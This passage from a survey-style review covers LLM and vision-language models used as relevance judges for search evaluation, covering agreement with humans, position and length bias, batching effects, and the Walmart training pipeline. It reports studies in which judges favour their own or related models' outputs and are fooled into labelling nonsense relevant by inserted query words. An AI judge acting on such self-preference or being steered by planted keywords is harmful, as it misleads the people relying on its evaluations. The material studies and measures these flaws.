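In this example, the judge is exactly as accurate as a person, yet it appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In a fair comparison, o3 agrees slightly less with single annotators (0.57–0.61) than the annotators agree with each other (0.64–0.68).

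The majority vote raised o3's kappa by only 0.04 to 0.08, less than we would expect if the annotators made mistakes independently. Annotators probably share some mistakes because certain items are hard for everyone. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern in texts from political science studies. They compared 13 language models with one human coder at a time. In the studies with the highest human agreement, the models matched that coder on about 89% of the texts where the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% of those where the other two disagreed. A majority label hides this difference because it doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

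*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a procedure that avoids the unequal comparison. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators. The model is an acceptable substitute if it does better than at least half of the annotators. On image queries, o3 would probably fail unless the test allowed for its lower cost, because its highest kappa with any annotator (0.61) is below the lowest kappa between two annotators (0.64).

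The result for caption queries is more favourable. Agreement between o3 and the expert was 0.66, and no majority vote inflated this figure because only the expert labelled those pairs. But this also means that agreement between people could not be measured on them, and it might have been higher too.

### Correct results that the benchmark counts as wrong

SVO-Probes usually lists one matching image per caption, although many other images in the collection may fit. A retrieval model gets no credit for returning one of those other images. Depending on the model and the direction of search, the first result was right for 6–21% of the 200 queries under the benchmark's own labels, compared with 54–90% under the human labels.

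COCO also leaves out many matches. *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (2025) cites an earlier check in which people found about 4.4 times as many matches as the dataset lists.

Missing labels also make it hard to tell the models apart. For caption queries on SVO-Probes, all six models scored between 10% and 13% under the benchmark's labels. Under the human labels, their scores ranged from 64% for CLIP to 80% for Qwen3-VL-Embed.

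The o3 labels reproduced most of this, with scores from 65% to 84% and the same best and worst models. In the published figures, the o3 and human labels put 11 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order for caption queries (a tau of 0.47) and 12 of 15 for image queries (0.60). Six models are too few to measure this agreement well, especially since several had similar scores and each score has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points.

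Qwen2.5-VL-FT is a Qwen model that Beňová and colleagues adapted for search. Its share of correct first results was 9 percentage points higher under o3's labels than under the expert's for caption queries, but 12 points lower for image queries. A developer comparing this model with another could reach a different conclusion depending on whose labels they used.

### Stricter than the expert on COCO

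For COCO, Beňová and colleagues relied on o3's labels and had the expert check 709 pairs from 24 queries. The two agreed on 88.8% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.76). But o3 accepted only 65% of the pairs that the expert accepted. When o3 accepted a pair, the expert agreed 83% of the time.

These rates imply that the expert accepted about 23% of the COCO pairs and o3 about 18%. By the same calculation, o3 accepted roughly 4% of the pairs that the expert rejected, compared with 14% of those that the majority rejected on SVO-Probes. o3 missed more matches on COCO, but its raw agreement was higher there because most of the pairs were wrong and easy to reject.

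Missed matches affect the retrieval models' scores. Under o3's labels, the first result on COCO was right for 40–93% of queries, depending on the model, and these figures are probably too low for at least some of the models.

A different judge also seems strict on COCO. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to check captions against images, and counted a rejection only if the model rejected the caption under two differently worded prompts. It still rejected 11% of the dataset's original captions. Two human annotators both rejected 3 of 50 original captions (6%), but this is weak evidence that the model is strict, since a sample of 50 is too small to rule out chance.

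The text judges at TREC, by contrast, overrated passages. The difference may come more from the instructions than from the images. UMBRELA has a grade for passages that only seem related, whereas the judge in the caption task has to check the subject, verb and object, and mark the pair incorrect if any element is wrong.

The expert who labeled the COCO results may also have accepted captions that other people would reject. One person's labels for 24 queries aren't enough to tell whether the judge was strict or the annotator was generous.

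### Judges that nearly always give the same answer

Beňová and colleagues also tested four cheaper ways to decide whether an image and a caption match. Two used the matching heads of BLIP-2 and FLAVA, which are components trained to make this decision. The third gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a yes/no prompt, and the fourth obtained yes/no decisions from Qwen3-VL-Embed.

Benchmarks often test such decisions on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs and report only accuracy. Two other rates are more informative. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct pairs that the model accepts, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect pairs that it rejects. If s is the share of correct pairs in the test:

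accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR

In a balanced test, s is 0.5 and accuracy is the average of the two rates. An accuracy of 63% could therefore come from a model that accepts 63% of correct pairs and rejects 63% of incorrect ones, or from one that accepts 32% of correct pairs and rejects 94% of incorrect ones.

The table gives accuracy on SVO-Probes' own balanced pairs, followed by the two rates on the human-labelled search results for caption queries and then image queries.

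| Method | Accuracy, balanced pairs | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 head | 63.4% | 23% / 13% | 94% / 94% |
| FLAVA head | 62.4% | 49% / 46% | 64% / 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL prompt | 86.8% | 76% / 74% | 83% / 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 84.2% | 90% / 92% | 59% / 50% |
| Always "no match" | 50.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The matching heads of BLIP-2 and FLAVA look almost equally good on the balanced pairs. On real search results, BLIP-2's head rejected 77–87% of the correct pairs, while FLAVA's rejected many correct pairs and accepted many incorrect ones. The two Qwen methods were also close on the balanced pairs, but Qwen3-VL-Embed accepted 41–50% of the incorrect search results, while the Qwen2.5-VL prompt accepted 16–17%.

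Such one-sided answers distort a search system's score. With the rates for caption queries, a system whose results are 50% correct would score 14.5% under BLIP-2's head and 65.5% under Qwen3-VL-Embed. A true difference of 10 points between two systems would shrink to 1.7 points under BLIP-2's head, 4.9 under Qwen3-VL-Embed and 5.9 under the Qwen2.5-VL prompt.

Accuracy can also mislead when most pairs are incorrect. On COCO, FLAVA's head predicted "no match" for practically every pair, and its accuracy for caption queries was 83% because o3 had labelled 83% of those pairs incorrect. Qwen3-VL-Embed accepted 93% of the correct pairs and rejected 77% of the incorrect ones, yet its accuracy was only 79%. Some of the pairs it seemed to accept wrongly may have been real matches, since o3 missed about a third of the matches in the expert's sample.

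These results are a reason for caution about a proposal in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) to use a VLM judge in place of incomplete labels for queries that exclude something, such as "a street without cars". The judge answers two questions about each image, and both answers must be right for the image to count. The paper reasons that models that do well on complex visual tasks can reliably answer simpler yes/no questions. But a model that does well on other tasks can still say yes or no too often, so the judge's two error rates need to be measured on the search results themselves.

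### A model trained to answer yes or no

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-RE*, trained a model specifically to make yes/no judgments of relevance between images and longer texts, such as conversations and encyclopedia sections. They considered intermediate labels like "somewhat relevant" but chose two labels because these are more common in practice and force a less ambiguous decision. They didn't compare the two approaches. A forced choice doesn't remove the ambiguity in a case. In their own example, a picture of a husky and a text about corgis are both about dogs, so whether the pair is relevant depends on whether the breed matters.

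Their solution is to define relevance in the prompt for each task. For car pictures, the instructions allow a yes only if the image shows exactly the attributes in the description. Adding such instructions improved the accuracy of the original LLaVA 1.5 model on five of six tasks. Training on yes/no pairs helped much more:

| Task | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | LLaVA-RE, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text and image | 49.3% | 97.7% |
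| Recipe ingredients and dish | 32.2% | 88.3% |
| Questions about charts (not in training) | 75.1% | 94.6% |
| Questions about infographics (not in training) | 70.9% | 80.8% |

The original model's 32.2% on recipes could also come from one-sided answers. The source dataset has one right picture and three wrong ones per recipe. If the test keeps that ratio, a model that always says yes would score 25%.

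The labels come from rules rather than human judgments. In the Wikipedia task, an image counts as relevant to the text of its own section but not to the general description of the same page. A person might well judge the image relevant to both, as NIST's assessors could in the Wikipedia image search. The trained model might also have learned to tell section text from page descriptions without using the image, so its score of 97.7% is weak evidence that it can judge relevance.

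Sun and colleagues found that LLaVA-RE tended to answer "Not Relevant" on six fine-grained tasks, such as matching car models or bird species to descriptions. They attribute this tendency to the difference between these tasks and the training data. The strict instructions may also have contributed. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the answers more balanced and more accurate, especially when the examples used the same text as the pair being judged.

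### Yes/no answers in video search

Yes/no answers can also improve the search results themselves. In TREC's 2025 video search task, systems searched about 1.4 million shots for those matching descriptions such as "a pink necktie". Awad reports in *TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search (AVS) Track Overview* that five human assessors watched shots in full, with sound, before giving them yes/no labels. The task had 20 queries and 29 submitted runs.

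The four best runs came from Ueki's system, described in *VLM-based Binary Judgment Re-ranking for TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search*. The system first ranked shots by the similarity between their images and the query, then showed frames from the top 2,000 shots to several VLMs and asked whether each frame contained the scene in the query. It used the probability that each model assigned to "YES" rather than counting the answers as votes. Each model's score for a shot was the highest probability among the shot's frames, and a weighted sum combined these scores with the original similarity. A shot could therefore move down the list without being removed, even if every model gave "YES" a low probability.

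Doan, Tran and colleagues, in *Exploiting Temporal and Semantic Diversity*, used the yes/no decisions directly:

final score = (1 − α) × original score + α × decision

The decision is 1 for a relevant shot and 0 otherwise, and α sets its weight. In *MLLM Frame Subset Ensembling for Audio-Visual Video QA*, Goulas, Galanopoulos and colleagues instead asked a model to rate relevance from 1 to 10. The scores below are mean average precision, estimated from partly labelled results.

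| System | Answer requested | Human labels | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ueki, best run | Yes/no, several models | 2024 | 0.351 | 0.526 |
| Doan and colleagues | Yes/no, one model | 2025 | 0.292 | 0.408 |
| Doan and colleagues | Yes/no, four models | 2025 | 0.292 | 0.436 |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 to 10, one model | 2025 | 0.337 | 0.421 |

Re-ranking helped every system, and Doan and colleagues gained a further 0.028 by using four models instead of one. The table can't show whether yes/no answers work better than ratings, because the systems used different models and started from different rankings.

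A large improvement in ranking doesn't require very accurate labels. Sheriff, Nolan and colleagues, in *Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in TREC 2025 Ad-hoc Video Search*, compared GPT-4.1-mini with human assessors on 1,000 pairs from earlier years. The model graded a single frame on a scale of 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as relevant. It was right for 88.1% of the pairs, but labeling every pair as not relevant would have been right for 85.6%. The model found 91 of the 144 relevant shots and wrongly accepted 66 others, for a kappa of about 0.53.

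The model missed over a third of the relevant shots, much as o3 missed matches on COCO, but it wrongly accepted so many others that it accepted slightly more shots overall than the assessors did. Some of these errors came from ambiguous words, such as accepting mopeds for "a man riding a scooter". Others came from judging a still frame. For a query about someone taking a picture with a phone, the model accepted frames of people raising their phones, although some of them never took the picture. Sheriff and colleagues also tried five frames per shot. The model then found more relevant shots, but it also wrongly accepted more, which cancelled out the gain.

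## Effects of order and length on the judgment

When a judge labels many candidates in one prompt, as o3 did in the caption test, their order can affect the labels. UMBRELA and Zalando's judge avoid this by assessing one item at a time. But even a one-item prompt lists the levels of the scale in some order, and the item's text can be long or short.

### How order and length enter a label

A language model writes its answer from left to right, so when it labels the twelfth of 25 candidates, it has already read the other 24 and written eleven labels, and any of these can affect the twelfth label. When it compares two images, it may favour the first or the last. A rating scale is also a list of options, so a judge that favours the first option will overrate items if the scale starts with the highest grade.

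Length is harder to separate from content. A long product description may show that a product fits the query when a short one doesn't, in which case a higher grade is correct. Verbosity bias is the part of the increase in grade that would remain if the longer text added no new information.

| Possible influence on the label | Does a one-item prompt remove it? |
|---|---|
| The candidate's place in the list | Yes |
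| The other candidates and their labels | Yes |
| The order of the scale's levels | No |
| The order of several criteria, such as category and visual similarity | Only if each criterion has its own prompt |
| The length of the description, caption or passage | No |
| Query words in a text that doesn't answer the query | No |

### An early test with images

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured order and length bias in early VLM judges. The judges assessed other models' answers to questions about images rather than search results. They scored single answers from 1 to 5, chose the better of two, or ranked several.

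| Task | Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini | GPT-4V judgments that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Correlation with human scores | 0.490 | 0.304 | 70% |
| Pair comparison | Accuracy, with ties / without ties | 0.636 / 0.773 | 0.509 / 0.615 | 79% |
| Batch ranking | Edit distance from the human order (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 62% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were much better at comparing pairs than at scoring or ranking. The first three measures have different scales, so they can't show whether this is true. The figures in the last column are easier to compare and support the conclusion for GPT-4V, although anchoring may have raised them.

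LLaVA showed the clearest position effect. When the ranking prompt contained a sequence such as "ABCD", LLaVA repeated that sequence in 88.2% of its answers. It was copying the prompt rather than preferring one place in the list, and adding more examples to the prompt reduced the copying.

To test whether length affects scores, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 expand answers without changing their intent. Average scores rose by 0.6 points when GPT-4V was the judge and by 0.75 when Gemini was, which are large increases on a five-point scale. Some of the expanded answers may have explained more, so human scores for them would be needed to show how much of the increase was bias. Length may affect relevance labels differently, since longer versions didn't always get higher grades in the passage test by Yu and colleagues.

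A shop could test its own judge by adding washing instructions or delivery terms to a product's description while keeping the photograph and title the same. These additions don't affect whether the product fits the query, so any rise in the grade would be verbosity bias.

### Choosing among images in VisionQ

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 309 questions from computer vision papers. Each question shows two to four outputs from competing methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The best of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the expected answer on 68.6% of the questions, compared with 32.2% by chance.

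Vu and colleagues call this figure "expert alignment", but the experts wrote the source papers, and the expected answer is always their own method or a variant of it. Two independent raters answered some of the questions without knowing which method was which. On the 88 questions where both made a choice, one picked the expected answer 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. Some of the judges' disagreement with the experts may therefore be reasonable.

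Six of the judges also saw each question in every cyclic order. For four images, these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Same image chosen in every order | Change in accuracy after a vote over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 20.4% | −8.7 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.7% | 41.1% | −6.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.5% | +4.2 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 44.3% | −2.3 |
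| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 51.1% | −3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 64.7% | −3.2 |
| Random choice | 32.2% | 13.8% | |

Among the three Gemma models, the larger ones were more consistent, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its choice on more than a third of the questions. Average accuracy doesn't reveal these changes, since some answers became right while others became wrong. For every judge, the average over all orders was within 4 points of the original accuracy.

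Three of the six models favoured the last image, choosing it 36% to 39% of the time, when uniform guessing would give 30%. The other three, all Gemma models, didn't favour it, so their choices were unstable but not consistently biased.

Vu and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-E4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on a larger set of questions from the same collection of papers. They showed it each training question with the images in every cyclic order, so that the right answer appeared equally often in each position. On 538 questions from papers outside the training set, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. The share of answers choosing the last image fell from 50.7% to 43.9%, still above the 38.8% of questions for which the last image was correct.

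Training without reordering added 2.0 points, training with one reordered copy of each question added 7.3, and training with every order added 10.6. The versions with more orders also had more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

### Several search results in one prompt

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how batching affects relevance labels. Three models graded text passages from 0 to 3 using UMBRELA's definitions, with 1 to 90 passages per prompt. The table gives GPT-4o's results for queries with 90 passages each, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. This is high when relevant passages get higher scores than irrelevant ones. The first figure is for a single round of labels and the second is for the average of 15 rounds.

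| Collection | 1 passage per prompt | 30 per prompt, shuffled | 90 per prompt, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal search | 20 / 29 | 20 / 36 | 14 / 29 |
| TREC 2019 | 34 / 51 | 32 / 52 | 22 / 50 |
| TREC-COVID | 63 / 72 | 64 / 77 | 53 / 73 |

With a single round, batches of 30 passages worked about as well as separate prompts, but batches of 90 did clearly worse. Towards the end of the long lists, the models barely distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and GPT-4o also had trouble in the middle.

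Averaging 15 rounds improved the results in every column, most of all for the shuffled batches. Part of the gain comes from the finer scale, since an average can be 1.4 or 1.6 while a single label can only be 1 or 2. The finer scale improves the score even if the individual labels are no closer to the human ones.

Korikov and colleagues also kept the passages in their original search order and split the list into batches. Scores then peaked at the start of each batch. With batches of 30, the passage at rank 31 could score higher because it came first in the second batch. A team that evaluates a search system should therefore shuffle the results before judging them. Otherwise, the judge may give items higher scores because of where the system ranked them.

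The quality of the documents graded earlier also affects the judgment. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* describes an experiment that placed either irrelevant or highly relevant documents before a fixed set of documents with a true grade of 2. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), the earlier documents influenced the later labels, more in some models than in others. Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe this in *Judged in Company* as a contrast effect, in which a document's grade moves away from the level of those before it. In an image search, a fair match could then get a lower grade after several excellent ones, and a weak system's results could look better when the model grades them separately from a strong system's.

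Xie and Alanwar measured how often models change individual decisions when spotting harmful comments, grading short answers and rating reviews. They did not test relevance judgments. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 texts per task in random batches of 25. Placing the same texts in new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short answers. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions.

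A check of overall quality would have missed most of this. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a positive item scores above a negative one, differed by at most 0.033 from its value with one-item prompts. Korikov and colleagues also measured overall quality and not the stability of each label, so their good results with batches are compatible with this.

Converting grades to yes/no labels can hide changes in the grades, as it did with the review ratings. Rating the reviews in new batches changed the number of stars for 16% to 21% of them, but only 3% to 4% crossed the cut between three and four stars. Most of the changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut. Yes/no labels are less stable when many items lie close to the cut, as partial matches often do in product search.

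### The order of the scale levels

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's choice of score depends on where that score appears in the prompt's list of levels, an effect that rating one item at a time doesn't remove. Six open models rated answers, stories and summaries. For a five-level scale, the researchers used ten orders of the list, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge that chose scores only by their descriptions would therefore pick each position 20% of the time.

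On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often (27.8%, against 16.8% for the last), and GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often. A fixed order can therefore raise one judge's grade and lower another's for the same item.

Using fewer levels did not eliminate the order bias. Xu and colleagues compared scales of two, three, five and nine levels using Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge chooses each position in the list of options equally often. For five of the six models, the bias was smallest with three or five levels. Gemma-3-27B had a V of 0.066 with three levels and 0.172 with two, which corresponds to choosing one of the two positions about 59% of the time. The study didn't test relevance labels, but it gives teams that ask for "relevant or not relevant" a reason to also try "not relevant or relevant".

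Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest, or naming them with letters or Roman numerals. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no fixed order will suit every judge.

The order of criteria also affects scores when one prompt asks for several ratings. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5. Asking about several criteria together can also make a judge more generous. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), asking about them together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the smaller of two judges answered "true" more often, especially for criteria early in the list. Both effects could occur in Wayfair's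 judge, which rates category and visual similarity together.

### Query words in irrelevant text

Superficial features other than length and order can also affect a label. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) noticed that passages wrongly labelled relevant often contained the query's words. With a basic prompt, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

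Researchers tested whether the query's words themselves caused the errors by inserting the query at a random place in nonsense passages of 100 random words. GPT-4 with the basic prompt labelled about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Two prompts with more detail reduced the problem. Scattering the query's words separately through the passage had less effect than inserting the whole query.

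The test covered nine models and also used real passages that both the model and NIST's assessors had rejected. GPT-4o resisted the nonsense well, but the real passages misled every model more than the nonsense did. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 usually gave these passages a 1, so counting only scores of 2 or higher as relevant would remove many of the errors.

Adding more random words to the nonsense passages had no consistent effect, except that GPT-4 made more errors on longer ones. Most of the larger models were also unaffected by an inserted sentence that stated that the passage contained the exact answer.

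The basic prompt produced good agreement with human labels, as measured by kappa, but was much easier to fool with these tricks. Ordinary test passages rarely contain deliberate manipulation, so vulnerability to it has little effect on kappa.

Later results are mixed. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) repeated the query and keyword insertion tests on two relevance judges and found generally small or negligible effects, although inserting whole sentences misled the judges badly. The small open models that Yu and colleagues tested differed widely in how easily the query's words misled them.

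Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran the same prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Newer versions were not consistently better, and they made some errors that their predecessors had not, partly because of superficial keyword matching. With the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 passages, exact agreement fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini.

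All these experiments inserted words into text. Product photographs can also contain words, on packaging or in an advertising banner, and a VLM judge can read them. A shop could test whether such words affect the judge by adding "red enamel teapot" to photographs of unrelated products and counting how many the judge accepts for that query.

### Swapping the order and counting reversals

The simplest test of position bias is to ask the same question twice with the order reversed. Suppose a judge chooses the better match for a query from each of 200 pairs of images. Image A comes first in run 1, and image B comes first in run 2.

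| | Run 2: chooses A | Run 2: chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: chooses A | 90 | 42 |
| Run 1: chooses B | 14 | 54 |

The judge reversed its choice on 42 + 14 = 56 pairs, or 28%. It chose whichever image came first in 42 of these pairs and whichever came second in 14. Without a preference for either position, the two numbers should be about equal, so this judge favours the first image. Over both runs, it chose the first image 132 + 96 = 228 times out of 400, or 57%. That figure alone looks mild because it doesn't show how many choices depended on the order.

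Some reversals would happen even without a swap, because models don't always repeat their answers. When Chen and colleagues ran the same ranking prompts six times, GPT-4V gave the same ranking in more than half of the runs for only 42% of the prompts. The team should therefore also repeat run 1 unchanged to see how many choices change. If 16 of the 200 do, the order probably accounts for most, but not all, of the 56 reversals.

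Checking the model's stated probabilities can't replace judging each pair of passages in both orders. In Yu and colleagues' test, about three quarters of the pairs where swapping the order changed the model's choice were ones where it assigned more than 95% probability to its choice both times.

The same test works for graded labels. The team reverses the order of the candidates or of the scale levels, then counts how many grades change and how many move across the cutoff between relevant and non-relevant.

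Averaging judgments over different orders cancels a consistent bias towards one position if every item appears in each position equally often. A few orders may be enough. In Xu and colleagues' test, three orders of the scale levels gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8%. Agreement improved mainly for judges with a strong bias.

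Accuracy also depends on whether votes or probabilities are combined across image orders. In VisionQ, a vote over orders made Gemma-4-E4B less accurate, partly because Vu and colleagues counted ties as wrong. On the larger question set, averaging the probabilities the same model gave each image raised accuracy by 9.7 points, almost as much as training on every order. Averaging needed 2.8 model calls per question, while the trained judge needed one.

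Shuffling a batch leaves each item with the same neighbours. When Xie and Alanwar took majority votes over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the differences in labels between two sets of batches remained. Much of this was because the majority takes many votes to settle in close cases. They estimated that 42% to 45% would have remained even if the choice of neighbours had no lasting effect. When the neighbours varied too, the majority over 15 different batches still disagreed with one-item labels on 8% to 18% of decisions.

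Averaging scores across orders also leaves errors that occur in every order. If an image should score 0 and the judge gives it a 2 in first place and a 1 in last place, the average of 1.5 is free of the position effect but still far too high. Averaging also doesn't help when a judge gives too little weight to the question. In VisionQ, six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when the prompt asked only which image was better overall. A search judge that behaved this way would favour attractive photographs over relevant ones in any order.

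Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions for reuse. This avoids much of the extra computation when the instructions are long and the items are short, but saves less when each item has its own photograph and a long description.

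## Judges related to the systems they grade

Order and length can distort a judge's labels for any search system. A different problem arises when the judge is related to one of the systems, because its errors then tend to favour that system. Three situations are easy to confuse:

- The judge grades text that it wrote itself and scores it too highly, which is self-preference.
- The judge grades items written by people, but a related model chose or ordered them.
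- The search system learned from the judge's own labels, including the wrong ones.

The last two are forms of circularity, and they can occur even if the judge had no part in creating the items.

### Judges that grade their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models, whether or not it recognises those outputs as its own. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better.

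A judge may also vote almost at random on questions that it can't answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability the judge gave to voting for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model. If the judge favours the replacement just as much, it probably favoured its own answer because the question was hard, not because it wrote the answer.

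On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still favoured their own answers. On a set of general requests, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own answers a 22.3% chance of winning when they were worse, and the control accounted for less than half of that.

A judge can also favour text from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers that the judges had not written themselves. They then compared different judges' support for the same model's answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, although Yi's answers were the weakest overall. The advantage for the judge's own family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Hiding which model wrote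 an answer is unlikely to remove such effects. In medical tests in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), self-preference was slightly weaker when the judges knew which model had written each answer.

In image search, the judge usually hasn't written anything it grades, so self-preference matters mainly when a model writes product descriptions or captions. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, by Balog, Metzler and Qin of Google DeepMind, tested for this bias with text passages. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged both versions. The rewritten passages received low grades slightly more often than the originals. This is evidence against a general preference for AI-written text, but it covers only one pair of closely related models.

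### Rankers built on related models

The same paper tested whether judges favour search systems that use language models. BM25, a standard word-matching method, retrieved 100 passages per query, and several language models reordered them. For comparison, the researchers sorted the same passages by NIST's human labels, which gives the best possible order under those labels. The table shows nDCG at position 10 for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections.

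| Ranking | NIST's labels, 2019 / 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 / 0.483 | 0.712 / 0.719 |
| RankT5, a trained ranking model | 0.731 / 0.696 | 0.916 / 0.899 |
| FLAN-UL2, comparing pairs | 0.734 / 0.718 | 0.928 / 0.917 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 0.747 / 0.699 | 0.947 / 0.933 |
| Sorted by NIST's labels | 0.892 / 0.871 | 0.864 / 0.824 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all three language-model rankings above the one sorted by human labels. The paper calls this a clear and substantial bias, but any second judge would produce part of the effect, because a ranking sorted by one assessor's labels also reflects that assessor's mistakes and personal preferences. In Parry and colleagues' test, even a human-made ranking scored at most 0.81 under other people's labels.

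The two rankings made by comparing pairs are a cleaner test because they use the same method with different models, FLAN-UL2 and Gemini. With NIST's labels, their scores did not differ significantly in either year, and the FLAN-UL2 ranking was slightly ahead in 2020. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the Gemini ranking scored significantly higher in both years.

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The team's system first ranked documents with a weighted mix of signals, giving the largest weight to UMBRELA grades from Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.6 Sol then reordered the top 30. The team scored the rankings before and after reordering on 22 topics, using labels from three judges.

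| Judge | nDCG@10 before GPT-5.6 Sol | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.574 | 0.627 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.635 | 0.620 |

The GPT judge showed the largest improvement from the GPT re-ranker, while the Qwen judge gave a higher score to the version that relied more on Qwen's grades. With only 22 topics, chance could explain some of these differences. Still, a developer who used just one of the judges could have reached the opposite conclusion about the re-ranker.

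Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight re-ranking models into yes/no judges. Each judge tended to give its own ranking the highest score. This is largely a result of the test's design, because a re-ranker that labels every passage above a certain score relevant has already put those passages at the top of its own list.

The scores judges give other models are more informative. Judges usually put re-rankers from their own family next. Judges from two older families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, also favoured each other. They sometimes scored Rank1, a family that reasons before answering, hardly above BM25, although it scores well above BM25 on NIST's labels. A good kappa doesn't rule out this bias. The Rank1 judges also favoured their own family, though their kappas with NIST's assessors were 0.38 to 0.48 when they answered directly, close to UMBRELA's.

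Other tests found little favouritism. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on the 2023 Deep Learning collection. GPT-4's labels raised scores in general, but the extra gain for GPT-based systems was only 0.032 in mean average precision and 0.018 in nDCG, and the nDCG gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 in average precision relative to traditional systems. *SynDL* (2024), an earlier paper on a related collection, reports that GPT-based systems did not rank higher under GPT-4's labels.

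The size of the effect thus depends on the models and on how the system uses them. Every model judge in the Wikipedia image test favoured CLIP-based systems, and the effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between two groups of systems.

### Walmart's training labels

Training a search system on a judge's labels can tie it much more closely to that judge. *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Walmart. Customers search with a photograph, either alone to find similar products (similarity queries) or with text that requests a change, such as the same sofa in another colour (modifier queries).

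Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly all of the work that people would otherwise have done:

1. It found products in catalogue photographs, cropped them out to serve as query images, and wrote the text of the modifier queries.
2. An existing search model retrieved candidate products for each query, and Gemini labelled each candidate on a four-level scale.
3. Walmart trained a new search model on these labels. The new model retrieved more candidates, including wrong products that it had ranked highly, and Gemini labelled those too.
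4. Walmart repeated the third step until the search model stopped improving, which took three rounds.

The team ended up with about 3.5 million labelled pairs. Gemini did not judge every pair, because the team also made altered copies of queries, for example by replacing the crop with the whole photograph, and reused the original labels.

The judge sees the query's image and text and the product's image and details. It writes a short explanation before choosing a label. The prompt defines the levels as follows:

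| Label | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact | Matches the query in all specifications and in appearance |
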